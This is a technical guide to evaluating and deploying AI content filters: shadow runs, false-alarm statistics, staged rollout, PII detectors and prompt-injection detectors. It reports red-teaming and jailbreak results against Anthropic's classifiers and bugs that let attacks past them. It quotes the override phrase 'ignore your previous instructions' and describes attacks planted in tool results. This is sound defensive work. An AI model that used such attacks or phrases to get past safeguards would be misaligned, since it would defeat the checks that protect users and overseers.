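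False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so the false-positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is right only if nearly all the flags were false alarms. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is 32% against the last-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison.

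That comparison covers four systems:

| System | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of such classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
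| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

Reading the prompt and reply together roughly halved both the refusals and the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but took 50% more computation. The cascade kept those gains with far less computation. The final system cut computation by another factor of eight, but it refused about 500 exchanges per million, compared with 360 for the cascade. The probe may be part of the reason, since in separate tests it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. The traffic may also have differed. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, and the systems guarded different Claude models at different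 times.

The final system's lower vulnerability rate is weak evidence that it is harder to break than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about half the time. The evidence that the final system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

Anthropic measured robustness separately from the shadow run because nobody knew which of the unflagged exchanges in production traffic were harmful. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and needed 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability. These figures show how much work a determined attacker may face, but they don't measure the share of harmful traffic the filter catches. Bounty figures can also leave out the strongest attackers. No bounty participant had found a universal jailbreak that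 drew fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The clearest reason to use real traffic is that thresholds tuned on public data can produce a different flag rate in production. The researchers had tuned the three earlier systems to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For the cascade, they tuned the second stage this way and set the first to forward nearly all known attacks to it. On production traffic, the three systems flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the rate on WildChat was 1.4 to 2.8 times as high.

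An error in that direction can reduce coverage, because a team willing to flag 0.1% of its traffic could have lowered the threshold and caught more. For a product used by chemists, the error could easily be in the opposite direction. Anthropic's month also included the Christmas holidays, when universities and laboratories are quieter, so its figure may be a little low for term time.

### A month without alarms

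Anthropic had hundreds of flags per million exchanges, but a small system can finish its shadow run with none, as *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports. Wu, an independent researcher, runs an agent that writes digests and analyses, and built an observer that reads them once a day. The observer looks for internal errors that the agent has turned into plausible text, such as an error page written up as a "platform crisis". It checks quality rather than safety, but Wu also had to decide when to let it act.

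The people who build a filter usually want to switch it on, so Wu set the conditions for doing so before reading the shadow data. Any kind of false alarm that would keep recurring had to be fixed. The filter also needed either one confirmed catch or a clean run, and it had to make almost no language model calls on a day without alarms.

On the first day, a rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared, and it would have done so every day. Wu fixed the problem within hours, and the observer then ran for 26 days without an alarm. After Wu switched it on, it raised no alarms during the 12 days the study recorded or in 56 more daily runs.

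Shadow mode works best for common, systematic mistakes, which appear almost at once, as one did on the first day. The 26 quiet days provide less information. With one run a day, they amount to 26 trials, so if the days are alike, the filter could still plausibly raise a false alarm on as many as 13% of days, or nearly one a week. Adding the 68 later runs lowers that limit to about 4%, or roughly one a month.

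As a rule of thumb, if a filter raises no false alarms on *n* harmless items, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 4/*n*. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a filter against unauthorised access to web applications, reports that the filter blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests and correctly gives an upper limit of 0.22%. The requests came from a traffic generator, so the limit applies only to the kinds of request that the generator could produce.

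A month without alarms isn't evidence of coverage either. In offline tests, the observer's fixed rules caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds, so Wu could have seen no alarms because nothing went wrong or because something went wrong in a new way. Wu reports the observer's precision in live use, the share of its alarms that were correct, as undefined because there were no alarms.

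A filter may also be silent because nobody has connected it properly. Before turning on enforcement, Wu found that the program that launched the observer never loaded the setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode. The observer's test suite had also been writing made-up failures into the live record for about two months. On the first day of enforcement, the reports described alarms as affecting the quality scores, although alarms could not affect them. Cunningham and colleagues encountered a more serious case, in which bugs in the surrounding software let attacks past a working classifier.

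The team can send a few known harmful test items through the live system every day and check that each one raises an alarm. If one doesn't, the team should not rely on a lack of alarms until it knows why. It should also mark the test items in the record so that nobody counts them as real traffic.

### Counting actions or sessions

False alarms add up faster in an agent's session than in a conversation, because an agent may take a hundred actions in one session. At the false-positive rate of 0.4% per action that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode, and if errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmless action gets blocked is

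1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

| Harmless actions in the session | Sessions with at least one false block |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 87% |

To keep false blocks to 1% of hundred-action sessions, the filter would need a rate of about 0.01% per action, forty times lower.

Errors are seldom independent. A developer who works on security tools may hit the filter all afternoon while a colleague who builds web pages never sees it. At 0.4% per action, a session of 100 actions has 0.4 false positives on average. If these always came in runs of ten, only about 4% of sessions would have any, though those sessions might be unusable. The 33% figure assumes independent errors, but a shadow log that identifies sessions lets the team measure the share of affected sessions directly. The log should report both the share of sessions with any false positives and the share with many, since the two problems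 need different fixes.

### Harm, conversations and private data

While a new filter runs in shadow mode, the harmful outputs it detects still reach people. In the running example, that is 950 outputs a day, or 13,300 over two weeks. If there was no filter before, the shadow run delays protection but doesn't cause this harm.

Google recommends inspecting before blocking, while Microsoft recommends starting with strict settings and relaxing them. The better choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. The bank should block suspicious payments from the first day and accept the false alarms, because it rated one miss as bad as 10,000 wrong blocks. For customers' own card numbers, it rated a miss as bad as only 5 wrong blocks, so it can record matches for two weeks without blocking them. It can also use both approaches in one filter, blocking outputs that score above 0.95 from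 the first day and only recording those between 0.5 and 0.95.

A shadow run can't show how people or agents respond to a block, because the conversation continues past the point where the filter would have stopped it. Suppose a customer asks about a deceased parent's account and the filter would wrongly block each of the next eight replies. The log would contain eight false positives, but with blocking on, the customer would have seen one and then perhaps rephrased the question, phoned the bank or given up. The team should therefore count the first would-be block in each conversation separately from later ones. The log is an even poorer guide to live behavior for agents, because a blocked agent may try another route and take actions that don't appear in the log.

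The log is itself a risk because, for a PII filter, it lists the most sensitive strings in the product, sorted by type. AWS's trace contains the original value of each match even if the filter masks it in the reply, and AWS's logs of model calls, if the developer has turned them on, keep the unmodified request. Google's service stores no content by default, but its shadow setting depends on logging, which may capture snippets of the text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends redaction and access controls to prevent the evaluation from leaking sensitive data.

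Most records need only the type of data, its position, the score and a masked value. Labellers need the full text of their sample, which the team can keep in a separate store that few people can open and that deletes its contents after a few weeks. Deletion should come after labelling. Microsoft keeps simulation data for 30 days, so a team that waits longer to label will find the data already deleted.

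### Moving to blocking

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling company agents, suggests starting enforcement with narrow rules for actions the team understands well and leaving ambiguous actions to human review. The team would extend blocking only once it understands how the filter's decisions differ from existing practice and how much work they create for reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers who receive too many harmless cases may learn to approve everything.

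The team can also begin with a small share of traffic. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives the example of sending 10% to a new version while the old one serves the rest, with an automatic return if the measurements get worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which is about changes to prompts, recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours. For the bank, a plan might look like this, with invented figures:

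| Stage | Customers subject to blocking | Move on when | Turn back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | None | 0.2% or fewer false alarms over a month, and every test item raises an alarm | |
| Trial | 5% | One week within limits | False alarms pass 0.3%, a test item gets through, or reviews take over a day |
| Wider trial | 50% | Two weeks within limits | Same |
| Full | All | | Same |

The bank should assign the trial by customer rather than by request. If each request had a 5% chance of going through the filter, a customer could get an answer and then be blocked when they asked the same question again, and an attacker could retry until a request skipped the filter. On Microsoft's platform, a developer can apply the trial filter to chosen customers by naming its configuration in each of their requests, which overrides the usual configuration for that request.

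Five per cent of a million daily outputs is 50,000. The filter wrongly blocks about 100 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.2% and about 150 at 0.3%, a difference too large to be chance, so one day is long enough to notice a rise in false positives. It is far too short to notice lost coverage, because only about 50 of those outputs are harmful. A filter with 95% coverage misses two or three of them and one with 90% misses five, and nobody sees the misses in either case. The rule for turning back therefore includes the test items, and the team should rerun its held-out attacks before each stage.

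Unlike the shadow run, the trial shows how people react. The bank can check whether the 5% rephrase, phone or abandon conversations more often than everyone else.

If the bank turns back, it should return to the last filter that worked. When the new filter is a replacement, the old one has to stay ready until the trial is over. If there was no earlier filter, the bank should return to shadow mode, except in the categories where it decided to block from the start. Wu's observer could be returned to shadow mode by changing a single setting, which made it reasonable to switch on a detector that had not yet caught anything. The bank should test its own switch in both directions before any customer depends on it.

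## Finding out why harmless text is flagged and repairing the detector

The false alarms found in a shadow run or a trial can have different causes, and half of them may come from one bad rule that somebody could fix in an afternoon. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms without fixing what caused them.

### Sorting the false alarms

In the running example, labellers read 400 flagged outputs and found 365 of them harmless. The bank's team could sort those 365 by cause, with invented figures:

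| Cause | Example | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | A mortgage reference has as many digits as an account number | 180 |
| Missing context | A phone number belongs to the bank's own helpline, which the filter has no way of knowing | 95 |
| Ambiguous policy | A reply greets the customer by full name, and nobody has decided whether that counts | 50 |
| Unfamiliar text | A reply contains a table of exchange rates, and the detector learned from ordinary sentences | 40 |

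If two people who know the written definition disagree about an item, the policy is ambiguous. If they agree, but only after looking at the customer's question or the bank's records, the filter lacked context. If they could tell from the flagged text alone, the filter had the information it needed but misclassified the text, either because a rule matched something it wasn't meant to match or because a trained model was trained on too little text of that kind.

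The team can check a diagnosis by changing one thing and rescoring the item. It might delete a suspicious word, add the customer's question or remove the formatting. It should make the same change to some known harmful items, because a change that lowers their scores too doesn't fix the detector.

Mortgage references cause nearly half the false alarms in the sample, or about 4,900 a day. A corrected rule that still caught every account number would raise the filter's precision from 8.7% to about 16%.

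A higher threshold could not do this. If the pattern gives every match the same score, a threshold high enough to release the mortgage references also releases the leaked account numbers. Trained detectors can have a similar problem. When Shire and Kim ran an injection detector on harmless prompts about security, it scored 32% of them at 0.9 or above and 63% at 0.1 or below. With so few scores in between, raising the threshold slightly would release almost none of the false alarms. Repairing a detector also changes its scores, so a team that sets a threshold first will have to set it again.

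### Patterns, checksums and context words

A simple pattern for card numbers matches any 16 digits, including a parcel's tracking code. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a more careful set of rules, used in a tool that swaps personal data in a user's message for realistic fakes before the message goes to a chatbot. Longer patterns run before shorter ones, so the rule for five-digit US postcodes can't match part of a nine-digit bank routing number.

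Many identifiers also carry a checksum, a built-in arithmetic test that catches typing errors. For card numbers it is the Luhn test:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The total must be divisible by 10.

For 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. US routing numbers have a similar test, in which the digits *d*₁ to *d*₉ must make

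3(*d*₁ + *d*₄ + *d*₇) + 7(*d*₂ + *d*₅ + *d*₈) + (*d*₃ + *d*₆ + *d*₉)

divisible by 10. About one random number in ten passes either test, so a checksum removes roughly nine in ten of the false alarms that random digits cause.

A checksum accepts every correctly written card number, but it rejects one with a mistyped digit and can't be applied to the last four digits alone. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), Hsu and Berlin of Cisco therefore flag anything the text presents as a card number and leave checksums to later software.

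Context words help with identifiers that have no distinctive form. Jathanna's rule for driving licences fires only if a phrase such as "driver's license" appears within 60 characters of the number. Requiring such a phrase can reduce coverage, because many real identifiers appear without one. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a public test set and compared their labels with the originals for five kinds of number, including card, passport and tax numbers. Where both sets of labels agreed that the text contained one of these numbers, a word naming it appeared in only 54% of cases. For card numbers the figure was 29%.

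Looser words such as "payment" or "ID" appeared in 80% of the agreed cases, but also in 28% of the cases counted only under the original labels. Words that name the identifier appeared in 0.24% of that second group. The gap is partly a result of Hsu and Berlin's definition, which required supporting context. Still, a team that uses context words should expect to choose between a short list that misses real leaks and a long one that brings back false alarms.

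### Names and places

Detecting names requires a trained tagger, a model that labels each word using the words around it. Taggers learn patterns from their training text that may not hold elsewhere. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Presidio, a widely used open-source PII tool that combines matching rules with a tagger, recognises the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia". Presidio also flags fictional people in word problems, such as an Alex who has five apples.

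A tagger that correctly recognises a name can still raise a false alarm, because the name may not be private. For example, a user who asks about tax benefits in Wyoming reveals much less than one who says they live there. Jathanna's tool does not flag a place name if it appears only in clauses that begin with phrases such as "what is" or "tell me about". This rule avoids flagging the tax question, but it could also let through "What is the nearest clinic to my house in Laramie?"

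Jathanna reports an F1 of 98.9% for the whole tool, where F1 combines precision *P* and coverage *C* as 2*PC*/(*P* + *C*). But he chose the tagger's confidence thresholds on the same queries he used for the evaluation, so the tool would probably score lower on new queries.

### Numbers in maths lessons

Maths lessons are among the hardest places to detect personal numbers. Zhou and colleagues studied 1,000 online tutoring sessions from which the tutoring company had removed personal data using Presidio and some rules of its own. Of the 4,648 altered messages, 65% contained at least one mistaken redaction. More than 99% of the driving licence redactions were wrong. In one division sum, the system had apparently mistaken the digits after the decimal point for a driving licence number.

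To see where the errors fell, the researchers marked passages with a lot of mathematical vocabulary and notation. These passages contained 2,539 false redactions and 520 correct ones, while the rest of the text contained 929 false redactions and 1,455 correct ones. (The researchers also state that 55.5% of false redactions fell in maths passages, but these counts imply 73%.) They had tuned the definition of a maths passage to capture as many false redactions as possible, which exaggerates the contrast, but the contrast went in the same direction at every setting they tried.

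They turned the sessions into a benchmark called MathEd-PII and ran several detectors on it:

| Detector | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 25.4% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 88.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which messages were maths | 88.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, basic prompt | 91.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told which messages were maths | 93.4% | 73.0% |

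Presidio wrongly flagged 3,386 strings as dates in a dataset that contained three real dates. A fraction such as 4/12 looks just like a date, and a checksum can't be used to distinguish them.

Zhou and colleagues report that prompts with the lesson context cut false positives by as much as 90% compared with Presidio, with similar coverage. In their counts by type, the reduction appears even larger for Gemini, from about 4,360 to 190. The lesson context contributed little to this reduction. Gemini also produced about 190 false positives with the basic prompt, so nearly all of its improvement came from replacing Presidio with a language model. Labelling the maths messages did help Claude, cutting its false positives from roughly 140 to 100. A more general warning about maths made both models slightly worse, though by less than the margin of error.

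Although overall coverage was equal, Gemini also caught less of the personal data in maths passages, 61.8% even with the labels, compared with 72.0% for Presidio. It made up for this in ordinary conversation, where it caught 81.5% and Presidio caught 75.6%. A team that requires at least 70% coverage in every part of a lesson would have to reject Gemini as a replacement or keep looking for what it misses in the maths.

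The benchmark probably overstates every detector's coverage because it doesn't label personal data that both the company's system and a language model overlooked. The model judged which redactions were correct and invented replacements for the missing data, since nobody outside the company could see the original text. Researchers checked the model's work on 100 sessions.

### The most sensitive details

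A filter can raise thousands of false alarms about fractions and still miss somebody's medical history. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a synthetic benchmark in 25 languages and sorted its 51 kinds of personal information by sensitivity. The highest tier includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. City and job title are in the lowest. They tested five detectors on 1,000 records:

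| Detector | Coverage of the most sensitive tier |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% |
| GLiNER, a small tagger | 42% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

Presidio caught 23% of the least sensitive items and did worst on the most sensitive ones, where a miss would do the most harm. This is probably because a criminal record or an illness has no fixed form for a pattern to match. The other four did best on the most sensitive tier. Presidio also caught only 2% of partial identifiers, such as initials or the last digits of a number.

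The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the tier labels may be unreliable. Two annotators gave the same tier to 90.5% of a sample, but most items belonged to the same few tiers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was only modestly better than that (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Mislabelled tiers are still unlikely to explain a gap between 7% and 77% on the same records.

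Before repairing a rule-based filter, a team should check whether it covers the most serious categories of harm at all. If it doesn't, it will still miss that content after its false alarms are removed.

### When people disagree about the definition

Some false alarms come from disagreements about what counts as personal information. One public dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin's definition excludes it. For five kinds of identifier in that dataset, 59% to 86% of the items marked as personal were marked only in the original labels, not under Hsu and Berlin's definition.

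The choice of labels can matter more than the choice of detector. Hsu and Berlin's detector caught 92% of Social Security numbers when scored against their own labels and 24% when scored against the original ones, with the same texts and predictions. Neither set of labels is entirely right. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed items and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time.

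The written definition needs to specify whether the bank's 50 replies that greet a customer by name count as leaks, because training cannot resolve that question.

Whether a filter should mask a personal detail sometimes depends on what the user is asking. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor with back pain who asks how to feel less tired after a shift. A filter that removes personal details before the question reaches an outside model would normally hide the job and the back pain, leaving little to answer. *CAPID* instead proposes keeping the details needed to answer the question and masking the rest, such as where the person lives.

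A small model trained to tell which personal details a question needs correctly judged 80% of the details it found in 150 real questions from Reddit. But it recognised only 68% of the unneeded details, so it would have let through about a third of them. A stricter policy could keep some of the benefit with less risk by always masking names and identifying codes, which almost no question in the study's synthetic dataset needed, and making exceptions only for details such as occupation and health.

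### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds eight kinds of personal data and is small enough to run on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). It is designed to flag information about private individuals but not public information, a distinction that pattern matching can't make.

The model scores every token for 33 possible labels. One means "not personal". The other 32 come from the eight categories, each with a label for the beginning, middle and end of a passage and one for a passage of a single token. Separate software, the decoder, then chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text. Leaving out small terms for the start and end, a sequence *y* has the score

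score(*y*) = Σ *s*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + Σ *a*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the model's score for a label at token *t*, and *a* is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. The decoder rules out impossible sequences, such as an end with no beginning.

Users can adjust six of these bonuses to trade precision against coverage. Suppose the model scores "Jordan" at 2.4 for "not personal" and 2.1 for a private person's name. With no bonuses, the decoder doesn't flag it. A bonus of 0.5 for starting a personal passage raises the name's score to 2.6, so the decoder flags it. A bonus for staying in "not personal" would make flagging less likely. Like a threshold, these settings change how readily the filter flags text without making it better at telling private names from public ones. OpenAI gives no figures for how much coverage the filter loses for a given gain in precision, so each team has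 to measure it.

The filter's results vary enormously between kinds of text:

| Test | Tested by | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text in six languages | OpenAI | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Passwords and keys in code | OpenAI | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| Medical and legal questions | OpenAI | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| Synthetic text from a similar source | Uppala | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Customer support | Uppala | 46.2% | 84.1% |
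| Medical questions | Uppala | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Financial documents | Uppala | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Tax forms, invoices and bank statements | Sadani and Kumar | 61.9% | 62.7% |

OpenAI also reports 96.8% precision on the first test after correcting the labels. A language model reviewed cases where the filter had flagged something the dataset did not, and OpenAI excluded those where a label seemed to be missing. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI did not correct for the filter's apparent misses, because the reviewing model was less reliable there.

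The outside figures come from Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, and from Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*. Uppala scores the filter more strictly than OpenAI does, counting a name as found only if the filter marks exactly the right characters. He advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance, but his figures appear to be the share of flags that were wrong. The share of harmless text flagged would be far smaller.

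Dates and names again cause many of the errors. Dates caused 44.5% of the false positives that Sadani and Kumar found. In Uppala's results, F1 averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.40 for people's names. Unusual formatting also causes false positives. In OpenAI's own tests, precision fell to 27% when people spelled out addresses in the phonetic alphabet, because "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names.

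Privacy Filter can catch most identifiers with a fixed form while rarely flagging harmless text. Hsu and Berlin set a threshold for each category so that detectors wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, Privacy Filter caught 99% of the email addresses and 95% of the phone numbers in one synthetic test set. A team could reasonably rely on it for email addresses and phone numbers while working on names and dates.

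### Over-defense

Injection detectors make a similar mistake, which researchers call over-defense. Attackers often write phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", so a detector can do well in training by learning the phrases. It will then flag a security lecture that quotes one.

Li and colleagues built the NotInject dataset to measure false positives, using harmless prompts with trigger words deliberately added. They concluded that detectors had learned individual words as shortcuts, and they trained a detector called PIGuard to rely less on such words. According to Shire and Kim, Li's team warned that NotInject might understate the problem, since real prompts vary more than prompts written around a list of words.

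PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, tests that concern with 1,472 harmless prompts about security and AI. They wrote 600 of the prompts and took the other 872 from public collections of chats and instructions, choosing those by topic and not by whether a detector had flagged them. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on all but one.

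The best detector they trained had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts there, but it flagged 31% of the harmless security prompts from public sources. Another detector, with an F1 of 0.983, flagged 46% of them. Even a crude keyword filter that caught only 3.5% of attacks flagged 23% of the full harmless set, which suggests that vocabulary causes much of the problem. The best detector also flagged 59% of prompts phrased as instructions, such as "act as a lawyer", compared with 25% of the rest.

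Shire and Kim then tried every threshold, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and false alarms on no more than 10% of the public security prompts. None of their three detectors had such a threshold. When it met the F1 target, the best detector still flagged at least 23% of those prompts on average. Shire and Kim also recalibrated the scores to match real probabilities more closely, but this didn't change the false alarms at the standard threshold of 0.5, because their method never moves a score across 0.5.

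Next they retrained two detectors with 419 extra harmless prompts full of security language, which they had written in a similar style to their own test prompts:

| Harmless prompts flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector, prompts they wrote | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Best detector, prompts from public sources | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| Second detector, prompts they wrote | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Second detector, prompts from public sources | 46.1% | 39.0% |

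The training taught the best detector to recognise prompts in the style of the hand-written examples as harmless, but almost nothing about prompts written by other people. A team that tested only on examples it had written would therefore think it had fixed the problem. The second detector's improvement on public prompts could be due to chance. Increasing the number of hand-written examples from 100 to 419 didn't help. Nobody has tested whether adding examples from the public sources would have worked, and that is the obvious thing for a team with its own traffic to try.

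The benchmark overstates how often an ordinary product would see such errors, since most users rarely discuss system prompts. But when attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Shire and Kim calculated that the best detector's precision would fall from 0.893 with nine harmless prompts per attack to 0.070 with 999. If all the harmless prompts were as difficult as the public security ones, precision at the latter ratio would be about 0.003, or one real attack in more than 300 alarms.

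### Injection checks on what tools return

An agent's injection check mostly scans records, lists and confirmations from tools, which look nothing like the prompts in most tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) tested fifteen detectors on this kind of tool output.

Liu used two sets of simulated tasks for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which come with the correct tool calls for each task. He ran those calls without a language model and saved what the tools returned. Since nobody had planted an attack, every result was harmless. He then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version, which avoids most disputes about labels.

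At their standard thresholds, the detectors flagged from none to over 90% of the harmless results. PIGuard, the detector designed to reduce over-defense, flagged 29.5% of them on AgentDojo. Because one flag can stop a whole task, it would have blocked 60% of the tasks. It gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

Liu also set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless items and measured how many attacks it still caught. He included BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code:

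| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo. False alarms were more predictable across agent tasks, as detectors that flagged many harmless results on one set usually did so on the other. False alarms on ordinary prose did not predict those on either set well.

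Training data explains much of this. A detector's performance seems to depend on whether it has trained on text of the same form as the text it checks. PIGuard had trained on BIPIA's emails and tables, with other attacks of the same kind inserted. It had also seen most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. That gave it no advantage, since it caught 52% of the attacks it had seen and 56% of those it hadn't. Horizon-Labs had trained on attacks planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found no overlap between the training data he checked and any of the three benchmarks.

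Changing the form of the text can reduce false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its coverage barely changed. Sheltron accepts a tag giving the text's source, and changing that tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 86% to 4%. Neither change made a poor detector good. Even with the field names removed, PIGuard caught only 3% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

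The coverage figures are probably optimistic, because the attacks were standard ones that nobody had adapted to a particular detector. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless items he used for the test. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo at its standard threshold, but with only 339 results, its true rate could still be about 1%. The tools were also simulated. The method is easy to copy, though, and a team can replay its own agent's tool calls to get harmless text in exactly the form its detector will receive.

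### Choosing a repair

To stop the detector from flagging the bank's mortgage references, the team only needs a better rule, which it can test against old logs the same day. For the other causes, the team can add context, rewrite the policy, retrain the detector or replace it. Each of these fixes can lower coverage, which the false-alarm count doesn't measure.

Adding context is usually the easiest repair. The filter might receive the customer's question along with the reply, or a tag that identifies a tool result. But a detector may not be able to use information of a kind it wasn't trained on. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request, a use its makers don't document, its false positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4% to 70% and it caught fewer attacks. An attacker can also supply misleading context. Hsu and Berlin's definition ignores a valid card number if the text labels it an order number,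 which is sensible for a shop's receipts, but an attacker who can influence the reply could have the model label a stolen card number that way. At least for the most serious harms, the team should rely only on context that its own software supplies, such as which database a value came from.

When people disagree about how an item should be labeled, the team should change the policy. Like any change to what the filter must catch, this needs approval from whoever controls the coverage floor. If the team also retrains the detector, it should score both versions against both the old and new labels to see how much of the improvement comes from the new policy.

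Retraining suits unfamiliar text and may need less data than a team expects. In Uppala's tests, an older model outperformed Privacy Filter on synthetic text in English after training on about 500 labelled examples, and in French, German and Spanish after 100. On medical questions, it needed about 1,000 examples and gained little from more. With so few examples, it did better when trained to detect personal text without classifying its type.

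OpenAI got larger gains by retraining Privacy Filter itself on the medical and legal questions. With 1% of the training data, precision rose from 41% to 89% and coverage from 80% to 87%. But that dataset counts only the questioner's own details as personal, so retraining on it would tend to teach the filter to ignore the names of doctors, relatives and opponents. The coverage score does not count any such misses.

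Extra harmless examples can also teach a detector that words attackers often use are safe. Shire and Kim's retrained detectors kept their F1 on ordinary data but lost one to three points on medical, legal, financial and programming text. To reduce this risk, the team can pair each new harmless example with a harmful one in the same style, so that the detector can't classify them by style alone. The team should also keep some of its real false alarms out of the training data, preferably from a different week or product, to check that the repair works on examples the detector hasn't seen.

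Replacement makes sense when the detector lacks a whole category or wasn't trained on the kind of text it has to check. It is the most disruptive choice, because the new detector will miss things the old one caught. The tutoring company could replace Presidio's date rule, which was wrong more than 3,000 times for three real dates, and keep the rules that rarely misfire. For names in maths passages, it could run both Presidio and the language model and flag anything either one finds. Presidio raised 330 false alarms about names across the 1,000 sessions, or about one for every three sessions, which may be acceptable if it catches children's names that the language model misses.

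## Setting thresholds for each deployment

After repairing the detector, the team can choose the score at which the filter acts. The right score depends on the product, its users and the task. The bank might run the same account-number check on its public chatbot and on an assistant for its fraud investigators, who work with account numbers all day. A leak to the public does far more damage than one to an investigator, so the two products need different thresholds.

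### The cost rule

Suppose the detector gives a reply a score *p*, and *p* is the true probability that the reply leaks an account number. Call the cost of a wrong block c_FP and the cost of a miss c_FN. Blocking does damage only if the reply was harmless, so it costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP on average. Letting the reply through costs *p* × c_FN on average. Blocking is therefore no worse than delivering when

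(1 − *p*) × c_FP ≤ *p* × c_FN

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how harmful a leak is relative to a wrong block, so the team can measure all harm in wrong blocks. If a leak from the public chatbot is as bad as 200 wrong blocks, and a leak in the investigators' assistant is as bad as 4, the thresholds are 1/201 (about 0.005) and 1/5 (0.2). For a reply with a 5% chance of containing a leak, the expected harm of blocking is 0.95 wrong blocks in either deployment. The expected harm of delivering it is 10 wrong blocks in the chatbot, so the filter should block it, but only 0.2 in the investigators' assistant, so the filter should let it through.

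When a miss is as bad as 200 wrong blocks, the threshold should be about 0.005, even though the filter will then block some replies that are 99.5% likely to be harmless. Low precision therefore doesn't prove a threshold wrong. The filter in the running example makes about 10.5 wrong blocks for each harmful output it stops. At a ratio of 200, it prevents far more harm than it causes, and its threshold may even be too high. If a miss is only as bad as 4 wrong blocks, the same filter causes more harm than it prevents.

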